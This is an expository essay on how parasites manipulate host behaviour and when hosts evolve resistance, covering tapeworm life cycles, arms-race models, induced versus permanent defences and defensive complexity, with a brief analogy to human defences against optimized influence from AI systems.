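# Host defences against parasitic manipulation, and human defences against AI influence

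## What parasitic manipulation is and how a host can answer it

A parasite lives in or on another organism, its host, and feeds at the host's expense. Some parasites also change how the host behaves or looks. Crickets that carry a horsehair worm, for example, seek out water and jump in. The adult worm then emerges into the habitat where it breeds, and the cricket usually dies. *Behavior out of control* (Hafer‐Hahmann, 2019) defines such a change as manipulation when the parasite causes it and it raises the parasite's fitness (its success in surviving and leaving offspring) beyond what ordinary exploitation of the host would give. *Parasites that Manipulate Their Hosts* (Thomas, Moore and colleagues) describes manipulation more loosely, as a parasite altering its host's behaviour for its own selective benefit, usually by raising its rate of transmission. The stricter definition excludes a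 worm that makes its host easier to catch only because its feeding weakens the host.

Some viruses, bacteria, single-celled parasites, fungi, worms and insects manipulate their hosts. According to *Invisible Designers* (Del Giudice, 2019), manipulation has evolved independently at least 20 times, and fossil ants show that fungi and worms were already manipulating hosts 30 to 50 million years ago. Most research concerns changes in the host that help a parasite reach its next host. Other changes move the host to a place that suits the parasite, as with the cricket, or make it guard the parasite. For example, after wasp larvae emerge from a caterpillar, it may stay coiled over their cocoons and thrash its head, which keeps predators away.

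### One life cycle, from copepod to bird

The tapeworm *Schistocephalus solidus* passes through three hosts. The adult reproduces in a fish-eating bird, and its eggs reach the water in the bird's droppings. A free-swimming larva hatches, and a copepod, a crustacean about a millimetre long, eats it. The larva develops inside the copepod until a three-spined stickleback, a small fish, eats the copepod. The worm then crosses the wall of the fish's gut and grows in the body cavity. Once it weighs about 50 milligrams, it can reproduce in a bird, and the cycle repeats when a bird eats the fish.

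The copepod and the stickleback are intermediate hosts, in which the parasite develops. The bird is the definitive host, in which the parasite reproduces sexually. Parasitologists call a parasite's passage from prey to predator trophic transmission. A perch that swallows an infected stickleback is a dead-end host, because the worm dies in it.

*The three-spined stickleback-Schistocephalus solidus system* (Barber and Scharsack, 2009) explains that many laboratories use this worm because researchers can culture it outside any animal and produce infective stages at will. Experimenters can therefore decide which animals become infected and know whether odd behaviour came before or after the infection.

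Hafer and Milinski (2015), in *When parasites disagree*, dropped a plate of laboratory-bred copepods by three millimetres to imitate a predator's failed strike, then scored how much each animal moved during a minute soon afterwards. Copepods whose worm was roughly four to nine days old moved less than uninfected ones. Their activity rose again between day 9 and day 13 after infection, at about the age when the worm becomes able to infect a fish. It rose only to the level of uninfected copepods, so the experiment is better evidence that the worm protects its host early on than that it later exposes the host to predators. The evidence for later exposure comes from predation trials and from older work, which found it mainly in how soon a frightened copepod starts moving again.

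The protection does reduce how often predators eat the host. Weinreich, Benesh and Milinski (2012), in *Suppression of predation on the intermediate host by two trophically-transmitted parasites*, let sticklebacks choose between copepods and found that the fish ate fewer of those with immature worms than of those without. A second parasite, a roundworm with a similar life cycle, protected its copepods about as much, which suggests that the two lineages evolved this protection separately. Across the available studies, the protection is weaker than the increase in predation risk that follows it.

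Why protect the host at all? A larva that reaches the stickleback too early dies there, although it has reached the right fish. Later the risk reverses, because a worm that is ready and stays put may die along with its copepod. In a simplified form that leaves out the worm's later growth, let S(t) be the chance that the copepod is still alive t days after infection, and E(t) the chance that a worm of that age establishes itself in a fish. A worm that changes hosts on day t succeeds with probability

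S(t) × E(t).

S falls with time and E rises. Their product peaks on the day when the proportional daily gain in E has fallen to the copepod's daily death rate. Until then the worm does better if nothing eats its copepod, and from then on it does better if a stickleback eats it.

*When to Go* (Hammerschmidt, Koch and colleagues, 2009) combined a model of this trade-off with experiments. Worms that changed hosts around the best time performed best in the fish, reproduced most successfully in the final host and had the fittest offspring. The copepods' behaviour switched at the same time. This is about as strong as evidence for an adaptation of the parasite gets, because it links the timing of the switch to the parasite's reproduction over a whole generation.

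The evidence for the fish stage is less clear. Svensson, Eghbal and colleagues (2022), in *How cunning is the puppet-master?*, caught sticklebacks in the Baltic and dropped a board towards the water above them to imitate a bird. All of the uninfected fish fled, but only 67% of the infected fish did. When the board came from the side, the difference was small enough to be chance. These fish had been infected in the wild, though, and bold fish may pick up more worms, so the worm may not have caused the difference in fleeing. Infection also varied with location. The worm was found in 117 of 165 sticklebacks from the beach and in none of 125 netted 200 metres from the shore. The worm may keep fish in the shallows, or fish there may eat more infected copepods, and counts like these can't show which explanation is right.

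This manipulation can evolve without the worm planning it. Suppose larvae differ genetically in how much of a quieting substance they release. Copepods carrying larvae that release more are more likely to survive until the worm is ready, so more of those larvae reach a fish and then a bird, and the trait spreads. A variant that stops quieting the copepod once the larva is infective spreads further still. *Host manipulation by parasites* (Cloutier, 2013), a review of the 2012 book of the same name, repeats the book's point that parasite evolution has no goal or direction. Biologists usually describe manipulation using Richard Dawkins's idea of the extended phenotype, which holds that a gene's effects can reach beyond the body that carries it. In these terms, a copepod's stillness is partly a trait of the worm. When biologists write that a parasite "wants" its host to behave in some way, they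 are using shorthand for an explanation of which genes spread.

### Three readings of a changed animal

An infected animal that behaves oddly may be showing an adaptation of the parasite, an adaptation of its own, or a by-product of illness. Wise de Valdez, in *Behavioral Parasitology*, gives tested cases of each. Small crustaceans infected with spiny-headed worms moved to where ducks feed, and ducks caught them more often than uninfected ones, as the parasite's life cycle requires. Bumblebees carrying fly larvae spent more time in the cold, and bees in the cold survived longer and held fewer fully developed larvae, so the behaviour benefited the host. Mosquito larvae filled by a parasitic roundworm became sluggish, which might have hidden them from predators until the worm could leave. But a predatory mosquito larva ate infected and uninfected larvae at equal rates, so the sluggishness looks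 like a by-product of illness.

The table compares an infected animal that shows the change with an equally infected animal that does not.

| Reading | Parasite's fitness | Host's fitness | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasite adaptation (manipulation) | Higher | Usually lower, sometimes higher for a time | Crustaceans that ducks catch more often |
| Host adaptation | Usually lower | Higher | Bumblebees that stay in the cold |
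| By-product of illness | Unchanged, or higher by accident | Usually lower | Sluggish mosquito larvae |

The "higher by accident" entry in the table is awkward to interpret. A worm takes energy from its host, so the hungry host takes more risks to feed, and a predator catches it. *An experimental conflict of interest between parasites reveals the mechanism*, a study of the same tapeworm, adds that if hunger alone already produces the best change for the parasite, selection would not favour a separate mechanism. The signs in the table would then look just like those of manipulation.

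Distinguishing manipulation from hunger takes other evidence, such as the timing of the change or whether it exposes the host to a predator the parasite can live in. Svensson and colleagues cite infected freshwater shrimps and snails whose behaviour should expose them more to birds that can host the parasite and less to fish that cannot. Hunger is unlikely to have such a selective effect, and it doesn't easily explain why an infected copepod would become less active at first and then more active within a few days.

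A behaviour's effect on the host can also mislead. In its first phase, *S. solidus* keeps its copepod alive, which benefits both for about a week. Del Giudice calls such parasites conditionally helpful and expects their net effect on the host to be negative in most cases, though it could be positive where predators are unusually dangerous. The same host's behaviour can also favour the host at first and the parasite later. House flies that spent at least eight hours at 40 °C soon after a fungal infection lived longer. Five days into the infection, heat no longer helped, and flies that had failed to cure themselves moved to cooler places, where the fungus grew better.

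### What a host can do about it

A host under this kind of attack has several possible answers, and one animal may combine them:

- Avoid infection: never take the parasite up, for instance by keeping away from places or food that carry it.
- Resist infection: keep the parasite out, kill it or limit its numbers.
- Resist manipulation: stay infected, but behave less as the parasite "wants".
- Tolerate: limit the fitness lost to the infection without reducing the parasite.
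- Partly resist: block or delay some parts of the manipulation, perhaps long enough to reproduce once more.
- Bypass: leave the manipulation in place but soften its effect on fitness, for instance by breeding before it begins.

Real defences do not always fit these categories. Some sticklebacks slow the growth of their tapeworm. The worm usually survives, but below 50 milligrams it cannot reproduce in a bird, and the fish suffers fewer symptoms. *Population‐level variation in parasite resistance due to differences in immune initiation* places this defence in a grey area between resistance and tolerance. Slowing the worm's growth may also reduce manipulation, since the fish's behaviour tends to change once the worm is larger.

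Killing a parasite and countering its control of behaviour are different defences. An immune system that destroys the worm also ends the manipulation, but it leaves the animal's nervous system as easy to manipulate as before. Conversely, a copepod that resists manipulation could carry a healthy worm for weeks and keep hiding from fish. If one population of hosts behaves more normally than another after exposure to a parasite, it may only have fewer live parasites. Hafer-Hahmann, who bred copepods over several generations to see whether resistance to manipulation evolves, therefore checked each animal under a microscope and kept uninfected animals apart as controls.

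### Arms races, and a question left lying

Coevolution occurs when two species each shape the selection that acts on the other. Where their interests conflict, it can become an arms race, in which each species' adaptations favour counter-adaptations in the other. Manipulation looks like a good candidate for such a race because it nearly always harms the host, and in trophic transmission the parasite's success means the host's death. Hafer‐Hahmann therefore reasons that selection should favour hosts that resist.

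Biologists generally expect parasites to adapt faster than their hosts, because parasites have large populations and short generations, but this need not hold in every case. Kalbe, Eizaguirre and colleagues (2016), in *Reciprocal cross infection of sticklebacks with the diphyllobothriidean cestode Schistocephalus solidus*, chose the stickleback and its tapeworm because their generation times are comparable, so neither should adapt much faster than the other.

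Besides differing in speed, the two sides of an arms race can differ in how much they lose by failing, as Richard Dawkins and John Krebs pointed out in *Arms Races between and within Species* (1979). A rabbit that loses a race with a fox dies, while a fox that loses only misses a meal, so selection for running speed acts more strongly on rabbits. By the same reasoning, a host doomed by its parasite ought to resist strongly. But Dawkins and Krebs also noted that an enemy can be so rare that its victims hardly evolve against it, so a host may barely respond if most of its ancestors never met the parasite. In 1994, Robert Poulin, Jacques Brodeur and Janice Moore applied this puzzle to manipulation in a paper whose title included the question "should hosts always lose?", and looked for the conditions under which selection would favour resistance.

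For the next two decades, research focused mostly on the parasites. Andrew Read and Victoria Braithwaite complained of this in 2012, in a short afterword to a chapter of the book that Cloutier reviewed. They observed that immunologists study how hosts kill pathogens, but that "next to nothing is known about the other kind" of defence. They divided these defences into two types: an animal's control of its behaviour could become harder to attack, or it could recalibrate to accommodate the attack. They also asked how much of the brain's complexity and redundancy exists because of manipulators, and expected such questions to become central to behavioural biology.

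Seven years later, Del Giudice knew of nobody who had followed up the idea. Nervous systems were the most neglected area. There were scattered leads on behaviour by then, and Hafer-Hahmann listed several. In one, a parasite manipulated crustaceans from a population familiar with it less than those from a population new to it. In another, wasps had inherited differences in how far a virus could redirect their egg-laying.

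### The same question, asked about people

The 2012 book ends with a chapter on manipulation between free-living animals, which also mentions human deceit. Cloutier reports that the biologist Alex Kacelnik raised a doubt in reply. He thought that internal parasites needed a theory of their own, because they have direct access to the hormones and pathways that drive behaviour, whereas a cuckoo chick has to work through what its foster parents see and hear. Del Giudice also sets cuckoos aside. Attempts to influence people with words and images work through sight and hearing, as the cuckoo chick does, which limits how much we can learn about them from internal parasites such as tapeworms.

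The process of selection carries over from parasites to influence on people. Optimized influence means messages or behaviour that someone has selected, by training or testing, for their measured effect on what people believe or do. A campaign does this when it tries a thousand versions of an appeal and keeps the one that influences the most readers, as does a developer who trains an AI system on how users respond. As with the worm, the process doesn't require an intention to deceive or guarantee that the effect is good for the person. Unlike biological manipulation, optimized influence need not harm anyone. For example, it includes a message selected because it persuades people to take a useful medicine.

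People ask the parasitologists' question about AI because AI systems can change faster than human defences. A developer can retrain a system many times while a court or an election office changes a single rule, and humans evolve too slowly to help. The defender's response time, the time needed to notice a new form of influence and change the defence, corresponds to generation time in the biology. The two kinds of defence also have human counterparts. A platform that removes a deceptive account keeps the influence out, much as an immune system would. A reader who sees the message and is not swayed by it is using the second kind, which Read and Braithwaite found almost nobody studying in animals.

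## Models of when resisting manipulation pays

Selection favours a defence against manipulation only if the defence saves hosts more offspring than they lose by having it. Biologists have few models of exactly this case but many more of prey escaping predators and of hosts fighting infection, so they have to base much of their reasoning about manipulation on those.

### Lives, dinners and rare enemies

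Dawkins and Krebs called the rabbit's advantage over the fox the "life-dinner principle", by which the side with more to lose should evolve ahead of the other. Between parasites and hosts, the principle usually favours the parasite. In the textbook section *Application of the "life-dinner" principle largely predetermines the outcome*, Flegr reasons that a parasite that loses to its host generally dies, while a host that loses generally gives up only part of its fitness. Flegr sets aside parasites that kill their hosts, arguing that a parasite usually does better if its host lives.

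That doesn't hold for an intermediate host in trophic transmission, which also has its life at stake. A tapeworm may even have slightly less at stake than its copepod, since sticklebacks also eat unmanipulated copepods. Judging by the stakes alone, selection on the host to resist should be at least as strong as selection on the parasite to manipulate.

But stakes in a single encounter don't settle how strong selection is. McLean, Herberstein and Kokko (2024), in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, put the life-dinner principle into equations. In their first model, N₁ prey live alongside N₂ predators. Each predator attacks a times per unit of time and succeeds with probability p. Prey die of other causes at rate μ₁ and predators at rate μ₂, and b measures how readily failed hunts starve a predator. If fitness is proportional to lifespan, then

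prey fitness = 1 / (μ₁ + a p N₂/N₁)

predator fitness = 1 / (μ₂ + b/(a p)).

McLean and colleagues then worked out how much each side would gain, in proportion to its present lifespan, from a small change in p. Selection is stronger on the prey only if

b < (a p)² × (N₂/N₁) × (μ₂/μ₁).

A low b means that predators easily survive a missed dinner, so the inequality does reflect the life-dinner principle. But prey usually outnumber their predators, often heavily, and that shrinks the right-hand side. With one attack per unit of time, half of them successful, equal background mortality and ten prey to each predator, b has to be below 0.025. This is the rare-enemy effect, and McLean and colleagues found that it overrides the life-dinner principle surprisingly easily. Other causes of death also matter, because without them selection would be equally strong on predator and prey, whatever the value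 of b.

The equations are about predators, but McLean and colleagues suggest that relative numbers should matter for parasites too. *Foraging on Prey that are Modified by Parasites* (Lafferty 1992) cites figures that give an idea of the size of the effect. About 5% of the dogwhelks (a kind of sea snail) in one population carried larval flukes. If those flukes manipulate their snails, selection acts on the genes for manipulation in every larva in a dogwhelk, but on the genes for resistance in only one dogwhelk in twenty. Even with equal stakes in each infection, the parasite's genes are exposed to selection about twenty times as often.

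In McLean and colleagues' second model, running speed evolves in both predators and prey, and the faster animal wins each chase. If predators are on average three standard deviations faster, the model's formula gives them a success rate of about 98%, and being slightly faster improves a prey animal's chances only about a tenth as much as it would if the two species were evenly matched. If resistance to manipulation also evolves in small steps, a host that nearly always loses control may gain almost nothing from the first step.

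### The definitive host's cheap meal

The definitive host could break the parasite's life cycle by refusing infected prey. Lafferty asked whether it should. The answer turns on a number, α, which compares how often predators eat infected and uninfected prey, relative to how common each is. Of the dogwhelks that oystercatchers ate, 13% were infected, against 5% in the population, so

α = (13/5) / (87/95) = 2.8.

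A predator that eats infected prey gains energy from them but loses some to the parasites it picks up. Refusing infected prey is worthwhile if the parasites take more energy than those prey provide, and infected meals become more numerous as α rises. Lafferty combined this comparison with a simulation of the predator and prey populations. Avoidance benefited predators only when the parasite took a lot of energy from them and changed the prey little. When the energy loss was moderate and the change in the prey was large enough, predators took in more energy than they would have without the parasite.

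In the intermediate case, where the parasite is harmful to predators and manipulates the prey moderately, predators would all be better off if they all refused infected prey, because the parasite would die out locally. But the first predator to refuse eats less than its neighbours, so refusal can't spread.

These conclusions assume that α measures how much easier infected prey are to catch. Lafferty points out that a predator that prefers large prey may seem to select infected ones because larger animals are older and have had longer to pick up parasites. The benefit to the predator disappears if infection raises prey deaths from every other cause in step with α, because fewer prey are then left to catch. Still, the model gives a good reason not to expect definitive hosts to rescue intermediate ones.

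### What the host still has to lose

Poulin, Brodeur and Moore's 1994 argument concerns a host that is already infected. It should oppose the manipulation if the future reproduction it would otherwise lose exceeds the cost of opposing. Let m be the risk of death that manipulation adds, v the share of the host's lifetime reproduction that still lies ahead, and c the cost of opposing, also as a share of lifetime reproduction. If opposition removes the added risk entirely, it pays when

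m × v > c.

A host's age affects v, the share of its lifetime reproduction still ahead. Suppose manipulation adds a risk of 0.4 and resisting it has a cost of 0.1. A young host with 90% of its reproduction ahead should resist, because it would otherwise lose an expected 36% of its lifetime reproduction. An old host with 20% ahead should give in, because its expected loss is 8%, which is less than the cost of resisting. The same parasite should therefore control old hosts more completely than young ones.

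This prediction assumes that opposing the parasite reduces a host's reproduction by roughly the same amount at every age, as it might if opposing used up a fixed amount of stored energy. If opposing instead reduces remaining reproduction by a tenth, v appears on both sides and cancels, so age makes no difference. Older animals may also carry more parasites, which could make them behave more oddly even if they resist as much as young ones, so a fair test has to compare young and old hosts with similar infections.

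For a host that breeds only once, v stays at 1 until it breeds and then drops to 0. It should resist manipulation strongly before breeding and not at all afterwards, so a defence that delays the manipulation until breeding is over is as good as one that prevents it entirely. For a host that breeds repeatedly, v falls in steps because each brood leaves fewer offspring still to come, so the effort it puts into defence should fall gradually. Either kind of host could also breed earlier, before the manipulation takes effect.

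If a parasite sterilises its host and the host cannot recover, v is 0. Selection on the host's own reproduction then does not favour resisting manipulation, even if the manipulation is certain to kill the host, so the host could have gained only by keeping the parasite out.

### Permanent and induced defences

Most hosts can't know in advance whether they will be infected. A permanent defence, such as a less easily disturbed signalling pathway, costs every host something, including those that never meet the parasite. Its benefit goes only to infected hosts, so it pays when

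P × m × v > c,

where P is the prevalence, the proportion of hosts that become infected. Suppose that 5% do, that manipulation adds 0.4 to their risk of death, and that half of their reproduction is still ahead. The average benefit is then 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.01, or 1% of lifetime reproduction. Selection removes a defence that costs 2%, even though it works perfectly. At this prevalence, not even certain death before any breeding would justify a permanent cost above 5%.

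Infection switches on an induced defence, so only infected hosts bear its cost. Prevalence then multiplies both the cost and the benefit, so it doesn't affect which is larger. The table uses the same invented numbers, averaged over all hosts. Its last row adds the cost of keeping an induced defence ready, such as maintaining whatever detects the parasite.

| Defence | Prevalence | Average benefit | Average cost | Result |
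|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent, costing 2% | 5% | 1% | 2% | Selected against |
| Permanent, costing 2% | 10% | 2% | 2% | Breaks even |
| Induced, costing infected hosts 2% | 5% | 1% | 0.1% | Favoured |
| Induced, plus 1% upkeep in all hosts | 5% | 1% | 1.1% | Selected against |

So an induced defence avoids most of the rare-enemy problem, but only if keeping it ready takes few resources and it begins before the manipulation does its damage.

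P is hard to measure because it should reflect a host's chance of being infected during its life, but a survey finds only the infected hosts that are still alive. Lafferty mentions small crustaceans in Argentine alpine lakes. Those that researchers found in the guts of fish commonly carried spiny-headed worms, but despite persistent searching, nobody had seen a living infected one in the water. A calculation based on the living animals would put the value of a defence at zero. In Lafferty's simulations, prevalence in the prey rose at first as the parasite manipulated its hosts more, then fell because predators removed infected prey so quickly.

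Prevalence can also vary over short distances. Among the Baltic sticklebacks that Svensson and colleagues studied, 71% were infected at the beach and none offshore. With the m and v used above, a permanent defence would be worth about 14% of lifetime reproduction at the beach and nothing offshore. If the two groups interbreed, selection acts on roughly the average of these two values.

*The coevolution of parasite virulence and host investment* (Best, Guth and Boots, 2025) models permanent and induced defences against infection, not manipulation. The permanent defence lowers the chance of infection but reduces every host's birth rate. The induced defence speeds recovery but makes infected hosts more likely to die, because an immune response also damages the body. The parasite can also evolve to grow faster, which helps it spread but kills more hosts.

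In most of the cases studied, defence did not simply increase with infection. When hosts were extremely crowded, prevalence rose so high that infection was almost inevitable, and hosts evolved to invest little in defence. The product above does not capture this because it assumes that the defence works. A host gains little from avoiding the parasite once if it soon gets infected anyway. Resistance to manipulation should be less affected by this problem, since it works while the parasite is present.

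At the same extreme densities, hosts of a parasite that sterilises them did not give up in this way but evolved high investment in both defences. When the parasite left fertility alone, longer-lived hosts invested relatively more in induced defence and shorter-lived hosts in permanent defence, partly because a permanent defence burdens a host for as long as it lives. An earlier version of the model in which only the host evolved did not produce this shift, so a calculation that holds the parasite fixed, as the table does, can get even the direction of an effect wrong.

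### Why parasites usually adapt faster

A defence that benefits a host today may stop working once the parasite adapts. Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017), in *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*, examined what determines which side adapts first. They used a game in which each population has two types. For example, the pathway that parasites target might come in two versions, with each parasite able to attack only one. A parasite wins if it matches its host and loses otherwise. When most parasites attack one version, hosts with the other do better and their descendants take over. Parasites then adapt to attack that version, and the cycle repeats.

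Veller and colleagues varied four things separately. Shorter generations, larger populations and stronger selection each helped a population both soon after the start and in the long run. More frequent mutation helped only in the long run, because both populations start with both types and so don't depend on new mutations at first. Population size matters partly because a useful variant is less likely to disappear by chance in a large population.

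The long-run advantage is easy to estimate if mutations are rare. A population that is losing stays in that position until a mutant of the other type appears and spreads. Let h be the rate at which losing hosts produce such a successful mutant, and q the rate for losing parasites. Hosts then wait 1/h on average to escape, and parasites 1/q. Ignoring harmful mutants that spread by luck, hosts are ahead for a fraction

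h / (h + q)

of the time. If parasites produce successful mutants twenty times as often, hosts are ahead a little under 5% of the time. Brief periods of successful resistance would be easy for a biologist to miss.

Several things could weaken this result. Not every parasite has shorter generations than its host. Kalbe and colleagues noted that the stickleback and its tapeworm have similar generation times. In McLean and colleagues' second model, either predator or prey could end up ahead, and it wasn't always the one with shorter generations. The parasite in the game can also regain control with a single change, whereas a nervous system with defensive complexity might require many. On the other hand, every host in the game meets a parasite. Where parasites are rare, selection on hosts is weaker, so hosts would adapt even more slowly.

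### When the slower side gains

Biologists call the advantage of faster evolution the Red Queen effect. *The Red King Effect* (Bergstrom and Lachmann, 2003) describes an exception in which the slower species gains. It occurs in mutualism, where both species benefit but their interests in how the benefit is divided may conflict. Veller and colleagues present this as a game in which each species can be generous or demanding. The first number in each cell is the payoff to species 1, and the second is the payoff to species 2.

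| | Species 2 generous | Species 2 demanding |
|---|---|---|
| Species 1 generous | k, k | 1, 2 |
| Species 1 demanding | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Here k lies between 0 and 2, and Bergstrom and Lachmann assumed infinitely large populations without mutation. Evolution ends with one species demanding and the other generous, and each does better as the demanding one. More starting points lead to the slower species being the demanding one if k is greater than 1, and to the faster species being the demanding one if k is less than 1. In a book chapter with the same main title, they explain the slower species' advantage as a kind of commitment, since a species that can't easily change its demand leaves its partner to adjust.

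Veller and colleagues found that when mutations are rare, differences in generation time and mutation rate stop mattering in the long run. Slightly weaker selection or a slightly smaller population then helps a species if k is below 1/(1 + w), where w is the strength of selection, and hurts it if k is above that value. Other changes to the model can also reverse the result. Gao, Li and Wang (2015) reversed it in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects* by adding rewards or making the payoffs unequal, and *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games* (2013) showed that faster evolution can win in mutualisms when more than two individuals interact at once.

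Damore and Gore (2011), in *A slowly evolving host moves first in symbiotic interactions*, modelled both parasites and mutualists. Each host in the model has its own population of symbionts, the smaller organisms that live with it, which evolve much faster than the host. The result is the same as in a game where the host has to move first and the symbionts respond.

Damore and Gore found that slow evolution, which amounts to moving first, helps hosts in mutualisms and handicaps them against parasites. In the mutualism game, if the host is demanding, its partner gets 1 for being generous and 0 for being demanding, so the partner is generous and the host gets 2. In the matching game, the host loses by moving first because the parasites adapt to match whichever version of the pathway it has.

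Their result depends on symbionts adapting to the individual host they live in. Bacteria and viruses can do that, but a single tapeworm larva can't, because it doesn't multiply inside its copepod. Veller and colleagues' comparison of whole populations fits such worms better. Neither model gives a slowly evolving host an advantage when the parasite's gain is the host's loss.

### Tolerance and mixed strategies

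A host may be able to avoid the race altogether. Little, Shuker and colleagues (2010), in *The Coevolution of Virulence*, describe an infected host's fitness, in its simplest form, as

W = W₀ − d × I,

where W₀ is its fitness without infection, I is the number of parasites it carries and d is the damage each one does. Resistance to infection lowers I. That harms the parasites, so any parasite that gets round the defence gains an advantage and spreads. Tolerance lowers d and leaves I alone. A parasite in a tolerant host has lost nothing that it could win back, which is why some biologists expect tolerance to slow coevolution down.

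Changes in prevalence also favour tolerance over resistance. As resistance spreads, infection becomes rarer, so further resistance brings less benefit. Tolerance doesn't reduce its own benefit in this way, and may even make infection more common by keeping infected hosts alive.

Little and colleagues doubt, however, that parasites will stay the same when hosts evolve tolerance. A fast-growing parasite normally risks killing its host before it can spread. If tolerant hosts survive faster growth, that risk shrinks, and selection may favour parasites that grow faster and spread more. Hosts without the tolerance are then worse off. Little and colleagues compare this with vaccines that relieve an illness without stopping its spread, which can also select for more harmful strains. The claim that tolerance provokes no counter-adaptation is therefore too strong, because tolerance can select for other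 changes in parasites even though it doesn't select for ways to break the defence.

How far this applies to manipulation depends on what the parasite needs from its host. If the parasite needs its host to be eaten, the host can't tolerate the manipulation in the ordinary sense, because it dies. The closest it can come is to work around the loss, for example by breeding early. Early breeding doesn't stop the parasite from reaching its next host, so it doesn't directly select for a response in the parasite unless the brood uses up energy the parasite needed. Resistance to manipulation does block transmission, so it strongly favours any parasite that can overcome it. If the parasite only needs the host to guard or carry it, the host may survive, and ordinary tolerance is then possible.

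Hosts can also combine defences. Dean, Childs and colleagues (2024), in *Host resources and parasite traits interact to determine the optimal combination*, modelled an animal with parasitic worms that divides its food between staying in good condition and four ways of dealing with the worms: killing larvae, clearing adult worms, repairing damage, and eating less to swallow fewer larvae. Combinations always did better than any single method, and the best ones consisted mostly of repair, which is a form of tolerance, with some resistance. Killing larvae was more worthwhile when the larvae matured slowly and were damaging, and clearing adults was more worthwhile when the larvae matured quickly and were less harmful. Eating less worked only for a short time, because the animal also lost nutrition.

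Some of this follows from how Dean and colleagues set up the model. They assume that investing more in any immune method brings diminishing returns. They also assume that killing worms harms the host's own tissue, increasingly steeply as the response gets stronger, while repairing damage does not. These assumptions are reasonable for large worms in the gut, but they make a mixture dominated by tolerance not very surprising. The worms in the model also don't evolve, so it can't show whether the best mixture would still be best after they adapted to it.

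## The theory that complex nervous systems are hard to hijack

In the matching game described above, a parasite that is losing to its host needs only one mutation to regain control. A host would gain time if the parasite needed several mutations at once, each useless or harmful without the others. Chastain, Antia and Bergstrom (2012), in *Defensive complexity in antagonistic coevolution*, modelled this protection and named it defensive complexity. They had the immune system in mind, and Del Giudice later extended the argument to nerves and hormones.

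The idea comes from cryptography. Chastain and colleagues quote a 1955 letter from the mathematician John Nash to the US National Security Agency. Nash expected that for almost any sufficiently complex cipher, the time needed to work out the key would grow exponentially with the key's length. An animal's internal signals resemble a cipher in that a parasite can steer the animal only by producing or altering signals in ways the animal's cells will act on.

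### A controller and an adversary

The model is a game between a controller (the host) and an adversary (the parasite). The controller turns a cue from its surroundings into internal signals. A set of if-then rules, called the control logic, then turns those signals into a response. The adversary can raise or lower any signal, and its fitness depends on the response.

Chastain and colleagues assume that the adversary can produce any signal but has no information about what the signals do. This is reasonable for viruses, since many of them already copy or block the immune system's messenger proteins. The controller's logic stays fixed while the adversary population evolves against it. The population therefore "learns" to manipulate the host only through mutation and selection over many generations.

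Suppose there are two signals, and the adversary gains most by lowering signal 1 and raising signal 2. The table uses invented numbers to show the adversary's fitness under a simple and a complex logic.

| Tampering | Simple logic | Complex logic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Signal 1 lowered | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Signal 2 raised | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Both | 1.10 | 1.10 |

Under the simple logic, a parasite with either mutation leaves more offspring, and its descendants then pick up the other. Under the complex logic, a parasite with only one of the mutations does worse than one that leaves the host alone, so selection favours the mutations only when they occur together. Biologists call this drop in reproductive success a fitness valley.

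For the simple logic, Chastain and colleagues estimate that the adversary needs about

1 / (μ√N)

generations, where N is the size of its population and μ is the rate of each mutation. For the complex logic, a small population needs about

e^((N − 1)δ) / μ

generations, where δ is the fitness penalty for changing only one signal. The exponential appears because the harmful mutation first has to spread through the whole population by luck, and luck of that sort becomes rapidly less likely as the population grows.

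With a mutation rate of 0.00001, a population of 400, a penalty of 0.01 and a final advantage of 0.1, the simple logic resists hijacking for 1/(0.00001 × 20) = 5,000 generations, and the complex one for 100,000 × e^3.99, or about 5.4 million. Both figures are rough, but they differ about a thousandfold. The second formula applies only up to a population of about 460 with the other values unchanged.

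Most of that difference comes from the penalty on the first mutation. Chastain and colleagues took their treatment of valleys from *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys* (Weissman, Desai and colleagues, 2009), which also covers the case in which the first mutation does no harm. A population of 400 then needs about 1/μ generations, or 100,000. That is still 20 times as long as with the simple logic, but far less than 5.4 million.

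So it matters a great deal whether a partial manipulation harms the parasite, and there is no general reason why it should. If a tapeworm disturbed one of two signals in its copepod and nothing happened, the worm would lose very little. But it would be seriously harmed if the disturbance made the copepod behave so oddly that a fish ate it too early.

### Adding more signals

Chastain and colleagues then prove a theorem about any number of signals, n. Because each signal can be raised, lowered or normal, there are 3ⁿ possible combinations. They design a logic under which the adversary gains only if it has altered every signal, and pays the penalty δ if it has altered some but not all. This logic needs at most 2n − 1 elementary operations, so the host's machinery grows in proportion to the number of signals. The adversary's expected learning time is at least of the order of

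(1/(1 − δ))^(n − 1) / (Nμ)

generations, which grows exponentially. The proof follows a family of parasites that has entered the valley. On average the family shrinks by a factor of 1 − δ each generation, and it has to last about n generations to collect n mutations. Its chance of lasting that long falls exponentially as n rises.

This minimum grows exponentially, but the growth is slow when the penalty is small. With a penalty of 0.01, each extra signal raises the minimum by about 1%, so doubling it takes about 70 signals. With a penalty of one half, each extra signal doubles it.

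The true waiting time is much longer than the minimum, which leaves out the wait for the right mutations. While mutants are rare, a family with a 1% disadvantage produces about 100 individuals before dying out. Each has one chance in 100,000 of producing the next mutation, so only about one family in a thousand produces that mutation. If the mutations had to come in a fixed order, each extra signal would multiply the wait by about a thousand. In Chastain and colleagues' design, they can come in any order, so the increase is smaller, at least for the first few signals, but still large.

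The theorem proves that such a logic exists. It doesn't show that evolution would find one, or that a logic built to penalise partial tampering would also control an animal well. The model assumes the host can choose among logics that all do the host's own job equally well.

### Very large parasite populations

Chastain and colleagues point out a limit to their own argument. In an extremely large population, some parasites acquire both mutations almost at once. If ineffective tampering also does the parasites little harm, they can break the complex logic faster than the simple one. With the numbers used here, this could happen in populations above roughly 600 million.

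The protection weakens long before that. In populations of intermediate size, the harmful mutation never takes over, but it keeps arising in a few individuals, and occasionally one of their descendants picks up the second mutation before the family dies out. Weissman and colleagues estimate the waiting time for this route as roughly δ/(Nμ²s), where s is the final advantage. The last two rows of the table use that formula for the complex logic.

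| Parasite population | Simple logic (generations) | Complex logic (generations) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 270,000 | 27 |
| 400 | 5,000 | 5.4 million | about 1,100 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |

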